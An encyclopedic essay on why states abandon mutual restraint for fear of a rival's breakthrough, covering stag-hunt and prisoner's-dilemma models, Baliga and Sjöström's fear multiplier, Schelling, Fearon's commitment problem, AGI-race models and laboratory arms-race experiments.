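# Fear of a rival's imminent breakthrough as a reason to abandon restraint

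## What it means to break restraint out of fear

Rival states sometimes hold back from developing or deploying a capability that both could have. They may do so under a treaty or an informal understanding, or without any agreement, each watching that the other also holds back. One side may break this restraint because it wants an advantage, or because it believes its rival is about to gain a capability that would leave it helpless. In the second case, it may want only safety.

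Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals, A and B, have agreed not to build a system that could find and destroy the other's missiles before launch. The agreement has held for ten years. Then A's intelligence service reports that B has been working on one in secret and is eight months from finishing. The report is based on one informant and some equipment purchases that could have an innocent explanation. A's leaders do not want a system of their own, which would be expensive and alarm their neighbours. But if the report is right and they do nothing, B may soon be able to dictate to them.

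A fears a breakthrough, an advance that observers expect to give its owner a large and sudden advantage over rivals. At the extreme the advantage is decisive, meaning that the owner can impose terms on a rival that can no longer resist effectively. Breaking restraint, which game theorists call defecting, means resuming, speeding up or hiding the restrained activity, or attacking the rival's programme. If A now starts building, its defection is defensive, because A acts to avoid being at B's mercy and would keep restraint if it were sure that B would. If B has been cheating to gain an advantage over a rival that keeps its word, B's defection is opportunistic. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) traces this distinction to Thucydides and to Thomas Hobbes, who held that men attack for gain, for safety or for reputation.

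Defensive action is pre-emptive when a state believes an attack is about to happen. Soviet intelligence officers searched for signs of such an attack during the RYAN alert of the early 1980s. Action is preventive when a state expects a danger to grow later. A's problem is preventive, since B has no finished system and may have no plan to use one. The problem comes from a power shift, an expected change in relative strength that would let B reopen bargains the two states settled when they were equals.

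### The forms of defection

A could withdraw from the agreement openly and start building. It could also hedge in secret, staying in the agreement while it assembles designers and a stock of parts so that it could finish quickly if it had to. A's leaders may think hedging is prudent, but if B finds out, B's leaders will receive a report much like the one that alarmed A.

When restraint means developing a technology carefully, a state can break it by dropping safety work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models this choice. Two countries pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most mental work, and each takes either a "baseline" or an "accelerated" path. A country accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. It can do this without an announcement or a new laboratory,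 so a rival may have trouble noticing.

Sabotaging or attacking a rival's programme sets it back without advancing one's own. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for states to respond to any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a single round and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. There is no clear line between sabotage and attack. Karl Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, counts cyber operations and assassination among the possible attacks on a rival's AI programme. A state would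 know who had launched a large air strike against it, but might not know who was behind a covert operation.

### Two payoff tables

Whether fear changes a state's decision depends on what the state stands to gain and lose. In arbitrary units, the outcome is worth R to A if both states show restraint, T if only A breaks it, P if both break it, and S if only B breaks it.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: B restrains | Prisoner's dilemma: B breaks | Stag hunt: B restrains | Stag hunt: B breaks |
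|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R = 10 | S = −30 | R = 10 | S = −30 |
| **A breaks** | T = 12 | P = 2 | T = 8 | P = 2 |

The tables differ only in T. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by breaking restraint whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 12 instead of 10, and if B breaks, A gets 2 instead of −30. B reasons the same way, so both break and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 10 each. In the stag hunt, also known as the assurance game, A prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and breaks only if it expects B to break. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of hunters who will eat well if they all stay at their posts to trap a stag, but lose it if one leaves to chase a rabbit.

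In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) observed that the prisoner's dilemma gives players both offensive and defensive reasons to defect. The stag hunt gives them only the defensive reason, so it is the natural model of a state that wants only safety. Officials do reason in this way, though they can overlook a possible outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared a British line alone, a Russian line alone and two lines, and recommended building, because two lines would leave Britain no worse off and a Russian line alone would leave it much worse off. The memorandum left out the case in which neither side built.

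Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety loses security whenever the other continues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reports the opposite argument from Katzke and Futerman and from Young. They argue that the race is a "trust dilemma" because racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology.

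In the RAND model, k is the extra chance of arriving first that a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not, G is the difference in value between arriving first and second, and c is the cost of a disaster-prone AGI, which both countries bear if either one accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when kG is larger than c, and a coordination game with the structure of the stag hunt when c is larger. For example, if accelerating adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and G is 80, then kG is 16, so a shared cost of 15 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 17 produces a stag hunt. Two governments that agree on every fact about the technology except the size of the danger could therefore believe they are in different games.

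### The tipping belief

In the stag hunt everything depends on how likely A thinks it is that B will break. Call that probability q. If A restrains, it can expect (1 − q)R + qS. If A breaks, it can expect (1 − q)T + qP. Breaking is better when

(1 − q)T + qP > (1 − q)R + qS,

which rearranges to

q > (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the tipping belief. If the probability that the rival will break restraint is above this value, a state does better by breaking it too. R − T is what A loses by breaking restraint when the rival would have kept it, and P − S is what A saves by breaking restraint when the rival also breaks it. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) derive the same threshold in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, using a simpler notation in which mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual conflict is worth 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, R − T is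 negative, so A breaks restraint at any q, including zero.

With R = 10, T = 8, P = 2 and S = −30, the tipping belief is 2/(2 + 32), or about 6%. A can prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, think B is very probably honest, and still do better by breaking, because above that level the risk of losing 32 by restraining alone outweighs the more likely loss of 2 from breaking needlessly. An uncertain intelligence report could easily move a government past that point.

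If P is instead −28, A suffers almost as much when both break restraint as when only A restrains itself. This could be because B's lead is too long for A to catch up, or because a race would be nearly as dangerous as defeat. The tipping belief becomes 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. B's system is as frightening as before, but breaking restraint now does little to protect A from it. If P fell below S, no value of q would justify defensive defection.

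The RAND model also has a tipping belief. Applying the formula to the model's payoffs gives a tipping belief of 1 − kG/c when the shared cost, c, is greater than kG. If kG is 16, the tipping belief is 20% at a shared cost of 20 and 90% at a shared cost of 160.

Jervis held that the loss from being exploited, S, contributes most to the problem. A starving hunter may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, because he cannot survive a mistake. Jervis illustrates this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria could not wait because it had strong neighbours on several sides, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' internal affairs before trouble reached it.

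Austria's conduct also illustrates what Jervis, following earlier writers, called the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. A state that arms for its own protection can raise its rival's estimate of q, and each state's fear can increase the other's even when both would have preferred to hold back. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when leaders do not know it exists. They assume their rival understands that their weapons are defensive, so they read any build-up in response as proof of aggression.

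### Three beliefs behind the motive

Fear can justify A in breaking restraint only if A's leaders believe that the breakthrough is near, that B would use it to harm them, and that breaking restraint would help. These beliefs rest on different evidence, and a government can be right about one and wrong about another.

Judging how near a rival is to a breakthrough depends partly on the technology and partly on what spies can see. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, on AI that would far exceed human abilities, argues that no obvious threshold marks the moment to launch an attack and that each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that the risk of war depends less on the actual distance to AGI than on what leaders believe about it, so a technically impossible breakthrough can still provoke an attack if leaders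 believe it is near.

The belief about harmful use concerns future intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that an adversary facing an American lead in AI may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. Each doubt weakens the case for preventive war. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, likewise argues that the strength of the motive depends on expectations such as how fast the state is declining, how inferior it will become and how probable a later war is.

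The probabilities behind these doubts multiply. In the first stag hunt, suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B's system would work and, if it did, a 50% chance that B would use it against A. Restraining alone then gives A a 25% chance of −30 and a 75% chance of 10, the payoff from mutual restraint, so its expected value is 0. With P still at 2, the tipping belief rises from 6% to 50%.

A large threat does not by itself show that breaking restraint would help, but it can seem to, which makes this belief the easiest to leave unexamined. Changing P from 2 to −28 moved the threshold to 50% even though B's capability and intentions stayed the same. Whether breaking restraint helps also depends on the form of defection. Starting a rival programme helps only if A can finish in time, and sabotage helps only if the delay to B outweighs the provocation. Patell and Guest mention another response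 to fear of an American lead, which is to develop AI increasingly recklessly in an effort to keep pace. This could leave the state that attempts it in greater danger than before.

### Fear and pretext

A state that breaks restraint for advantage has every reason to say it acted out of fear, because fear sounds better to allies and voters. An outsider sees the same laboratory or air strike in either case. The real motive depends on how the state's leaders valued the possible outcomes, which only they know. Even historians with access to the archives disagree about motives, as Baliga and Sjöström note of Tsar Nicholas I before the Crimean War. Insecurity explains Russia's wish to control the Turkish Straits about as well as greed does.

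Both motives are often present. A state may seize territory or resources because it fears losing access to them. Jervis cites Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War as partly a case of this. Leaders who already hold an advantage can describe keeping it as self-defence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war over AGI improbable, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. Officials may also engage in threat inflation, presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports, and may come to believe their own account.

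News of an approaching breakthrough makes the two motives even harder to separate, because it strengthens both. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, any of which may bring AGI and end the game. Suppose that a country accelerating alone nets 6 if AGI arrives in the current round and loses 2 if it does not. It does better to hold back unless the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above one in four. A report that a breakthrough is months away can therefore tempt a country that had held back only because cheating was not yet to its advantage.

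The definition of defensive defection suggests a test for telling it from opportunism. A state that would keep restraint if it were sure its rival would do the same should want a way to be sure, such as mutual inspection, while an opportunist should avoid one. The test is imperfect because a frightened state may refuse inspectors to hide its own weaknesses, and an opportunist may offer terms it knows the other side will reject.

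## The view that mutual fear alone can end restraint

Hobbes thought that people who wanted nothing from each other could still fight for safety, a motive he called "diffidence", which meant distrust in the seventeenth century. Some people, he argued, enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they could not survive long among such neighbours by only defending themselves, so they have to increase their own power too. In their 2011 article, Baliga and Sjöström use this passage to introduce the view that restraint can collapse even when almost everyone prefers it, because a few aggressors are enough if nobody can tell who they are.

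Baliga and Sjöström's main modern example is July 1914. Russia's generals thought a European war was inevitable and feared losing it before they could start fighting. Germany's war plan required defeating France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. So when Russia mobilised, Germany attacked France, although Russia had given assurances that its mobilisation was not directed at Germany. Baliga and Sjöström quote Henry Kissinger's judgement that neither country had made a demand on the other worth even a local war.

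Panic and bad planning could explain the outbreak of war in 1914. The stronger claim is that leaders who reason correctly, and know that their rivals do too, can still decide to abandon restraint.

### Schelling's burglar

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and each further layer of suspicion gives both of them another reason to fire first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) used this scene to introduce the problem of surprise attack between nuclear powers. He asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through such a "multiplier" when both sides are rational.

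Schelling at first found that mutual fear alone does not end restraint. In an example from his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, and both sides know these chances exactly. With these payoffs, a side does better to attack if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, both choose to hold back, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If A's chance is 80%, B attacks in self-defence, and A, foreseeing this, attacks too. Fear does not build up by degrees, because when the known risk is too small to make either side choose to attack, neither has any further reason to worry.

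Schelling found several conditions under which the multiplier returns. The householder may shoot from nerves, and each man's nervousness then increases the other's. A government may decide by a vote among people with different thresholds, so that a greater danger of attack produces more votes for attacking. The most interesting case for military planners involves warning systems. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given quality of radar, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. When a rival seems more dangerous, a rational government accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. Schelling showed that two equally trustworthy sides with identical warning systems could be better off if neither had one.

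These repairs all depend on error or a divided government. They leave open whether fear can spread between two unified governments whose systems work perfectly.

### How fear spreads from a few aggressors

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that mutual fear alone can end restraint if each government is unsure how reluctant the other is. In their model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that holds back while its rival builds loses d. A country that builds pays a cost c, and gains μ if its rival holds back. In a later article, they describe d as the motive of fear and μ as the motive of greed.

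Both countries know d and μ, but each knows only its own c. This cost includes money and anything else that makes leaders reluctant to build, such as moral scruples or other plans for the budget. In the notation of the payoff tables, R is 0, S is −d, P is −c and T is μ − c, so the tipping belief is (c − μ)/(d − μ), which is close to c/d when μ is very small. A country whose c is below μ builds no matter what it expects its rival to do. Such countries are the conquerors in Hobbes's argument, and there may be very few of them.

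To see how the fear spreads, suppose that 5% of the rivals a country might be facing would always break restraint. The other 95% would rather keep it, and for any probability s, the share of them with a tipping belief below s is 1.2s. Then 6% of these reluctant rivals have a tipping belief below 5%, and they break restraint purely from fear of the aggressors. Since 6% of 95% is 5.7%, the total share breaking restraint rises to 10.7%. A rival with a tipping belief of 8% would keep restraint at the original risk of 5%, but not at 10.7%. Adding all the rivals in its position brings the share to 17.2%, and the same reasoning repeats until every rival breaks restraint.

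| Steps of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share breaking, with 1.2s** | 5% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 24.6% | 42.7% | 100% | 100% |
| **Share breaking, with 0.8s** | 5% | 8.8% | 11.7% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.8% | 20.8% |

These steps take no time because they are only reasoning, and both governments can complete all of them before deciding or doing anything. Having fewer aggressors would not help much. If only 1% of rivals always broke restraint, the 1.2s chain would still reach everyone, in 17 steps instead of ten.

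With 0.8s, the chain stops near 21%, as each step frightens fewer additional rivals into breaking restraint than the step before. The outcome differs from the 1.2s case because of the most reluctant countries. With 0.8s, a fifth of the reluctant rivals would keep restraint even if they were certain of facing a country that would not. With 1.2s, none would, and every country has a tipping belief below about 83%. Having fewer aggressors does help with 0.8s, where cutting them from 5% to 1% lowers the final share from 21% to about 5%.

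Baliga and Sjöström express the dividing line as a "multiplier condition". Let F(c) be the share of possible rivals whose cost is c or less. The condition is that

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

When μ is small, the condition requires that at least 10% of rivals have a tipping belief below 10%, at least 20% have one below 20%, and so on up the scale. If the condition holds, then for any μ above zero, the game has only one equilibrium, in which both countries always build. If the condition fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some countries hold back.

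The proof is short. Suppose that the condition holds and that some countries nevertheless hold back. Then there must be a borderline country, with cost c*, that is indifferent between building and holding back. It expects its rival to build with probability F(c*), so its cost must exactly balance what building would bring it:

c* = (1 − F(c*))μ + F(c*)d.

Because μ is positive, the right-hand side is larger than F(c*)d. So c* is larger than F(c*)d, which contradicts the condition. There can therefore be no borderline, and everyone builds. The full proof also covers the case where the two countries have different borderlines.

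The theorem assumes that the countries choose once and simultaneously, and that their costs are independent and vary continuously. It also assumes that even the most reluctant country would rather build than be the only one without the weapon, and that each country is quite unsure about the other. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the spiral cannot start if either country's preferences are public knowledge, or if almost all possible rivals have nearly the same cost. They contrast their result with an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, which contains only "greedy" states and "security seekers". If every security seeker has a tipping belief of 30% and 5% of states are greedy, the chance of facing a greedy state is too low to make any security seeker build. The spiral requires a series of intermediate countries, each slightly more reluctant than the last.

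Under the theorem's multiplier condition, restraint would never begin, yet the view is meant to explain why restraint ends after lasting for years. News of a breakthrough can explain the change because it alters d. If costs run evenly from zero to some maximum and μ is tiny, the multiplier in the chain is d divided by that maximum. Suppose it is 0.8, so that very few rivals would break restraint. Then scientists on both sides learn that the weapon would be more powerful than they had thought, and d, the loss from facing it unarmed, rises by half. The multiplier is now 1.2, and everyone breaks restraint, even though neither government has become greedier or learned anything new about the other's intentions.

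This is the strongest form of the case that mutual fear alone can end restraint. The case's weakest point is that it requires almost every state to believe it would be better off building the weapon than being caught without it. If enough states thought a race would be as disastrous as defeat, the chain of mutual fear would stop.

### Messages that calm and messages that inflame

If ignorance of each other's preferences causes the trouble, the two governments could try talking. But every country, even an aggressor, wants its rival to hold back, so every country has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Game theorists call such claims cheap talk, because a government gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them. Baliga and Sjöström proved that cheap talk can still work.

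They divide countries into three groups by how much building would cost them. The "very tough" have the lowest costs and include all the aggressors, while the "peaceable" have the highest costs and make up the great majority. Between them are the "fairly tough", which mainly want to do whatever their rival does. Before deciding, each country announces either "Dove" or "Hawk". Peaceable countries say Dove sincerely, and very tough countries say it to deceive. The fairly tough say Hawk, which removes all doubt about what the rival will do but provokes any rival that has said Dove, and both then build. If both say Hawk, each learns that the other is not an outright aggressor, and neither builds. If both say Dove, the peaceable hold back and accept a small risk of meeting a deceiver.

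The announcements stop the spiral because they remove the fairly tough countries from the group that says Dove. Fear of the aggressors had spread to everyone else through those countries. Without them in the group, a peaceable country has to worry only about the very tough ones.

Solving the model's equations for an example shows how much talk can achieve. Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, d is 10, and μ is 0.01, so that one possible rival in 800 is an aggressor. Without talk, both countries build with certainty. With talk, about 92% of countries are peaceable, and the chance that neither builds is about 85%. If μ is 0.1, so that one rival in 80 is an aggressor, that chance falls to about 62%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the probability of a race can come as close to zero as one likes, but the aggressors may have to be extremely rare.

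They also find historical examples of the different kinds of talker. Britain was a sincere dove in 1912, when it tried to prevent a naval race with Germany. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but the Germans took a hawkish stance and the race went ahead. Hitler was an insincere dove when he signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935. Ronald Reagan talked like a hawk about the Soviet Union but later concluded successful arms control agreements with it.

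Messages can also feed the spiral. In the 2011 article, Baliga and Sjöström argue that a third party, whom they call a provocateur, can do this through cheap talk. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada and derail the Israeli–Palestinian peace process. In their model, each side is more inclined to act aggressively the more it expects aggression, so a provocateur can feed the spiral by making each side expect worse of the other, without changing what either side wants.

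Baliga and Sjöström say that the hopeful result also does not apply when the advantage of moving first is large, because a country would then be tempted to strike even a rival it trusted. By definition, a breakthrough gives its owner a large advantage. Whether talk could help therefore depends on whether governments would value that advantage for itself, which would make μ large, or would want only to keep a rival from having it.

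### When the breakthrough is near

Baliga and Sjöström's countries choose once, so their model has nothing to say about how near the breakthrough is. The RAND model of the AGI race does. In its many-round version, Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country settles on one path, baseline or accelerated, for the whole race. Mutual restraint is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

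The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the probability that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round, so 1 − p is the probability that it does.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline path arrives first when its rival accelerates. It is less than 0.5, the chance that each has when both choose the same path.
- A is the value of arriving first and B the value of arriving second.
- c is the cost of a disaster-prone AGI, which falls on both countries if either accelerates.
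- C is what a country earns from AI in each round before AGI arrives if both stay on the baseline path.
- F is what it earns in each such round if it accelerates alone.

If AGI arrives, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by having accelerated alone. In each round that AGI does not arrive, it gives up C − F. The nearer AGI is, the more weight the gain carries relative to the loss.

If A − B = 80, x = 0.3, c = 10 and C − F = 1, accelerating alone is worth 16 before the shared cost, as in the earlier example. After that cost, the country is 6 better off if AGI arrives, and it loses 1 in every round without AGI. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, the left-hand side of the condition is about 0.67, and restraint holds. At 20% it is 1.5, and restraint fails. Restraint fails whenever the chance is above one in seven, or about 14%.

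If the shared cost rises to 20 and C − F stays at 1, a country that accelerates alone ends up 4 worse off when AGI arrives, so restraint holds however near AGI is. If accelerating alone instead left a country 1 better off per round before AGI, rather than 1 worse off, countries would accelerate while AGI was remote and hold back once its chance of arriving in each round passed 20%. News that AGI is near can therefore push two governments in opposite directions if they disagree about how dangerous a hurried AGI would be.

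A and B affect the condition only through the difference between them. Suppose one government values arriving first at 180 and second at 100, while another values them at 85 and 5. The first would prosper either way but wants the larger gain, while the second would get little more from winning than an escape from ruin. The gap is 80 for both, so in this model both break restraint at the same point, whether they are driven by desire for their own success or fear of a rival's.

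This creates a problem for the idea of defensive defection. The condition describes a country whose rival is keeping restraint, so the frightened government would accelerate even if it were sure its rival would not. Restraint here means careful development, so one country still reaches AGI first, and under mutual restraint each has a 50% chance of coming second. A government that regards second place as ruin is not safe under such an agreement, even if both sides keep it.

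The threat of retaliation can make restraint last longer. The condition above assumes that the rival never reacts, but Abraham and colleagues also consider an agreement under which any acceleration leads both countries to accelerate for the rest of the race. Suppose, in the same example, that a country earns 3 per round if both hold back, 2 if it accelerates alone and 1 if both accelerate. With the shared cost at 10, restraint lasts until the chance of AGI passes two in three per round, compared with one in seven before. Past that point, the game will probably end before there is time to retaliate. The threat also works only if each country can detect what the other is doing, which Abraham and colleagues stress requires some means of verification.

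Their model assumes that both countries have the same information and assess the risks alike, so no spiral of suspicion can occur in it. They leave private information for later work. Combining the two models suggests how approaching AGI could start a spiral. If countries privately held different estimates of c, those with low estimates would accelerate first as AGI approached, and the rest would not know how many such countries there were. The number of aggressors, which Baliga and Sjöström took as given, would grow as the breakthrough drew closer.

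### Fear in the laboratory

These models show that fear could end restraint among rational players, but experiments are needed to test whether people actually attack from fear. A useful experiment has to remove every other reason for attacking, so the attacker must have nothing to win.

The pre-emptive strike game meets this requirement. Each of two players holds some money and can pay a small sum to inflict a larger loss on the other. An attacker gains only safety from attack, and both players do better if neither attacks. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) found that a significant proportion of participants attacked anyway. When the experiment divided participants into arbitrary groups, they were no more likely to attack a member of another group than one of their own. Simunovic's thesis on the same design, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes participants as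 paying to protect what they had left, even when it was unreasonable to expect an attack.

Players in this game could also attack out of spite, since the other player loses more from an attack than the attacker does. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested both explanations with 176 participants and found that fear, not spite, led to attacks. This is the clearest evidence that some people will attack even when they would prefer peace.

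In a related game that lasts for many rounds, the player who strikes first is safe from then on, while the victim loses almost everything. Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan found that fear could lead up to 80% of participants to strike, although striking brought no material gain. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, University of Nottingham, 2019) added an arms race to this design. In it, 228 undergraduates at Monash University in Australia played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could spend AU$1 on a "token", which represented a rocket. In any round a player could also pay AU$1.50 to "deactivate" the other. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all past lottery earnings and 90% of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, an attack ruined both. Players who cared only about money, and knew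 this of each other, would never buy a rocket or attack.

The experimenters ran four versions of the game. In the basic version, each player could see the other's rockets. In another, the rockets were hidden, and in a third, one player began half a rocket ahead. In the fourth, one player had the same head start, but the two could also bargain in every round over how to split AU$7. If they agreed, the split replaced their lottery earnings for that round.

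| Version | Pairs | Pairs with an attack | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Hidden rockets | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Unequal start | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Unequal start with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

Fear explains well why players bought rockets. In a survey after the basic and hidden versions, 82% of those who had bought rockets said they did so for insurance or security, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack. In 12 of the 29 basic pairs, both players bought a rocket at every opportunity, each spending AU$12 on weapons that neither wanted to use.

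The attacks are harder to interpret. In the basic version, one player moved ahead in 17 pairs. The leader attacked in 13 of these, nine times as soon as the lead appeared. A leader was in no immediate danger, because an attack by the weaker player would have failed. The leader may have feared being overtaken, which would make the motive preventive, but attacking also saved the cost of further rockets. Three of the 13 attacks came in the last round, when the leader had nothing left to fear. Abbink and colleagues compare those three to players in other games destroying money out of spite.

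Hiding the rockets sharply reduced attacks but not rocket purchases. When students could not tell whether they were ahead, almost none risked attacking. There were three attacks in that version, and one was a mistake, according to the student who made it. The students were arming against attacks that rarely came, which fits the view that uncertainty increases fear. But the same uncertainty kept them from attacking, so fear of a stronger opponent can preserve restraint in attacking while ending restraint in arming.

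Two studies from 2026 use a game that looks more like the race for AGI but is worse at isolating fear. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The leader at the end won a prize of 100, but could lose everything in a setback, which became more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. The experimenters set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%.

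The experimenters' preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The experimenters then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most robust pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest statistical model, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe by about 1.8. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this effect was weaker and not significant in every version of the analysis.

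Fernández Domingos and Han interpret these patterns as fear of falling behind, but the payoffs allow other explanations. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reproduced the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They report that a player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 in that round against a Safe opponent and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, while a player who chose Safe earned 1.0 and 0.6. Unsafe therefore earned more in every round whatever the opponent did, so greed alone could explain the choice. The setback also threatened only the winner, so a player who was far behind and expected to lose could choose Unsafe at little risk and without fear.

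Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The models also reacted to a rival in different ways. The opponent's last move best predicted the choices of Claude Sonnet 5, as it did for people, while the gap between the players best predicted those of GPT-5-nano.

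We can learn little about fear in machines from these figures. When the experimenters tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing only the story around the game, or the labels on the two choices, could change how it played.

The human results in the same comparison are more relevant to the multiplier. Individual participants' rates of Unsafe play covered almost the whole range at every level of risk, while each model's rates stayed within a much narrower band. Baliga and Sjöström's spiral depends on rivals having many different thresholds, which seems to be true of a human population. Even so, no experiment produced the complete collapse that their theorem predicts. In the basic arms race, 16 of 29 pairs finished without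 an attack.

### From students to states

The students in the experiment, who played for an average of AU$31.50, are a poor substitute for governments. They could not consult advisers, send spies or talk to the other player, and one started a war by accidentally pressing the wrong button. Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with expert staff might come closer to the shared confidence in each other's rationality that would let both sides disarm. But they add that, in theory, even a small loss of that confidence can change what rational players do.

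Governments also differ from individuals because they are groups. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had three-person groups play the pre-emptive strike game. They note earlier findings that belonging to a group activates greed. If this is true of cabinets, their fear is more mixed with greed than experiments on individuals suggest. Another difference is that officials with different thresholds may share a decision, as in Schelling's divided government. Each new report of danger then persuades a few more of them, so fear can build gradually inside a state even if every official is calm.

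The experiments support the premise that some people attack to be safe when they have nothing else to gain. They cannot show how many governments would do so, or at what level of danger, and the outcome of the chain depends on both. In the example, a multiplier of 0.8 left four-fifths of states at peace and a multiplier of 1.2 left none. Nobody has measured the multiplier for any real pair of rivals.

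## The view that a threatened state should act before the rival succeeds

Baliga and Sjöström's spiral of fear starts only if each government is unsure how reluctant the other is. Another argument for breaking restraint applies even when a state knows its rival's aims and strength exactly, if it also knows that the rival will soon be strong enough to rewrite whatever the two have agreed. On this view, the threatened state should use its strength while it still has it. Political scientists mostly use the argument to explain wars, but politicians have used it to justify them. In October 2002, President George W. Bush said in Cincinnati that the United States could not wait for final proof of the danger from Iraq, because the proof might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud".

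### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they both value. They could avoid the destruction by agreeing beforehand to a division similar to the one a war would produce. One of his answers was the commitment problem. Two states may fail to reach a bargain they both prefer to war because one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can stop it.

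Suppose A and B share control of a region that yields 100 a year for ten years. If they went to war, the winner would get the whole region for the remaining years, and each side would lose 100 by fighting. A has a 60% chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 to A and 0.4 × 1,000 − 100 = 300 to B. If they instead divide the yield peacefully, with 55 a year for A and 45 for B, they get 550 and 450 over the ten years, so both prefer this to war.

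Now suppose B is a year away from a breakthrough that will cut A's chance of winning to 10%. After that, A would expect to lose 10 from a war (0.1 × 900 − 100 = −10), so it would have to accept whatever share B offered, even none. B can promise today to keep paying 55 a year, but from the second year it would gain by stopping, and A could not make it continue. B can reliably hand over only the first year's yield of 100. A expects 500 from war now, so it attacks, even though the war wastes 200 and both governments knew every number in advance.

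| A's chance of winning after the breakthrough | Value to A of war from year two | Most that B can reliably offer A | Value to A of war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 422 | 522 | 500 |
| 50% | 350 | 450 | 500 |
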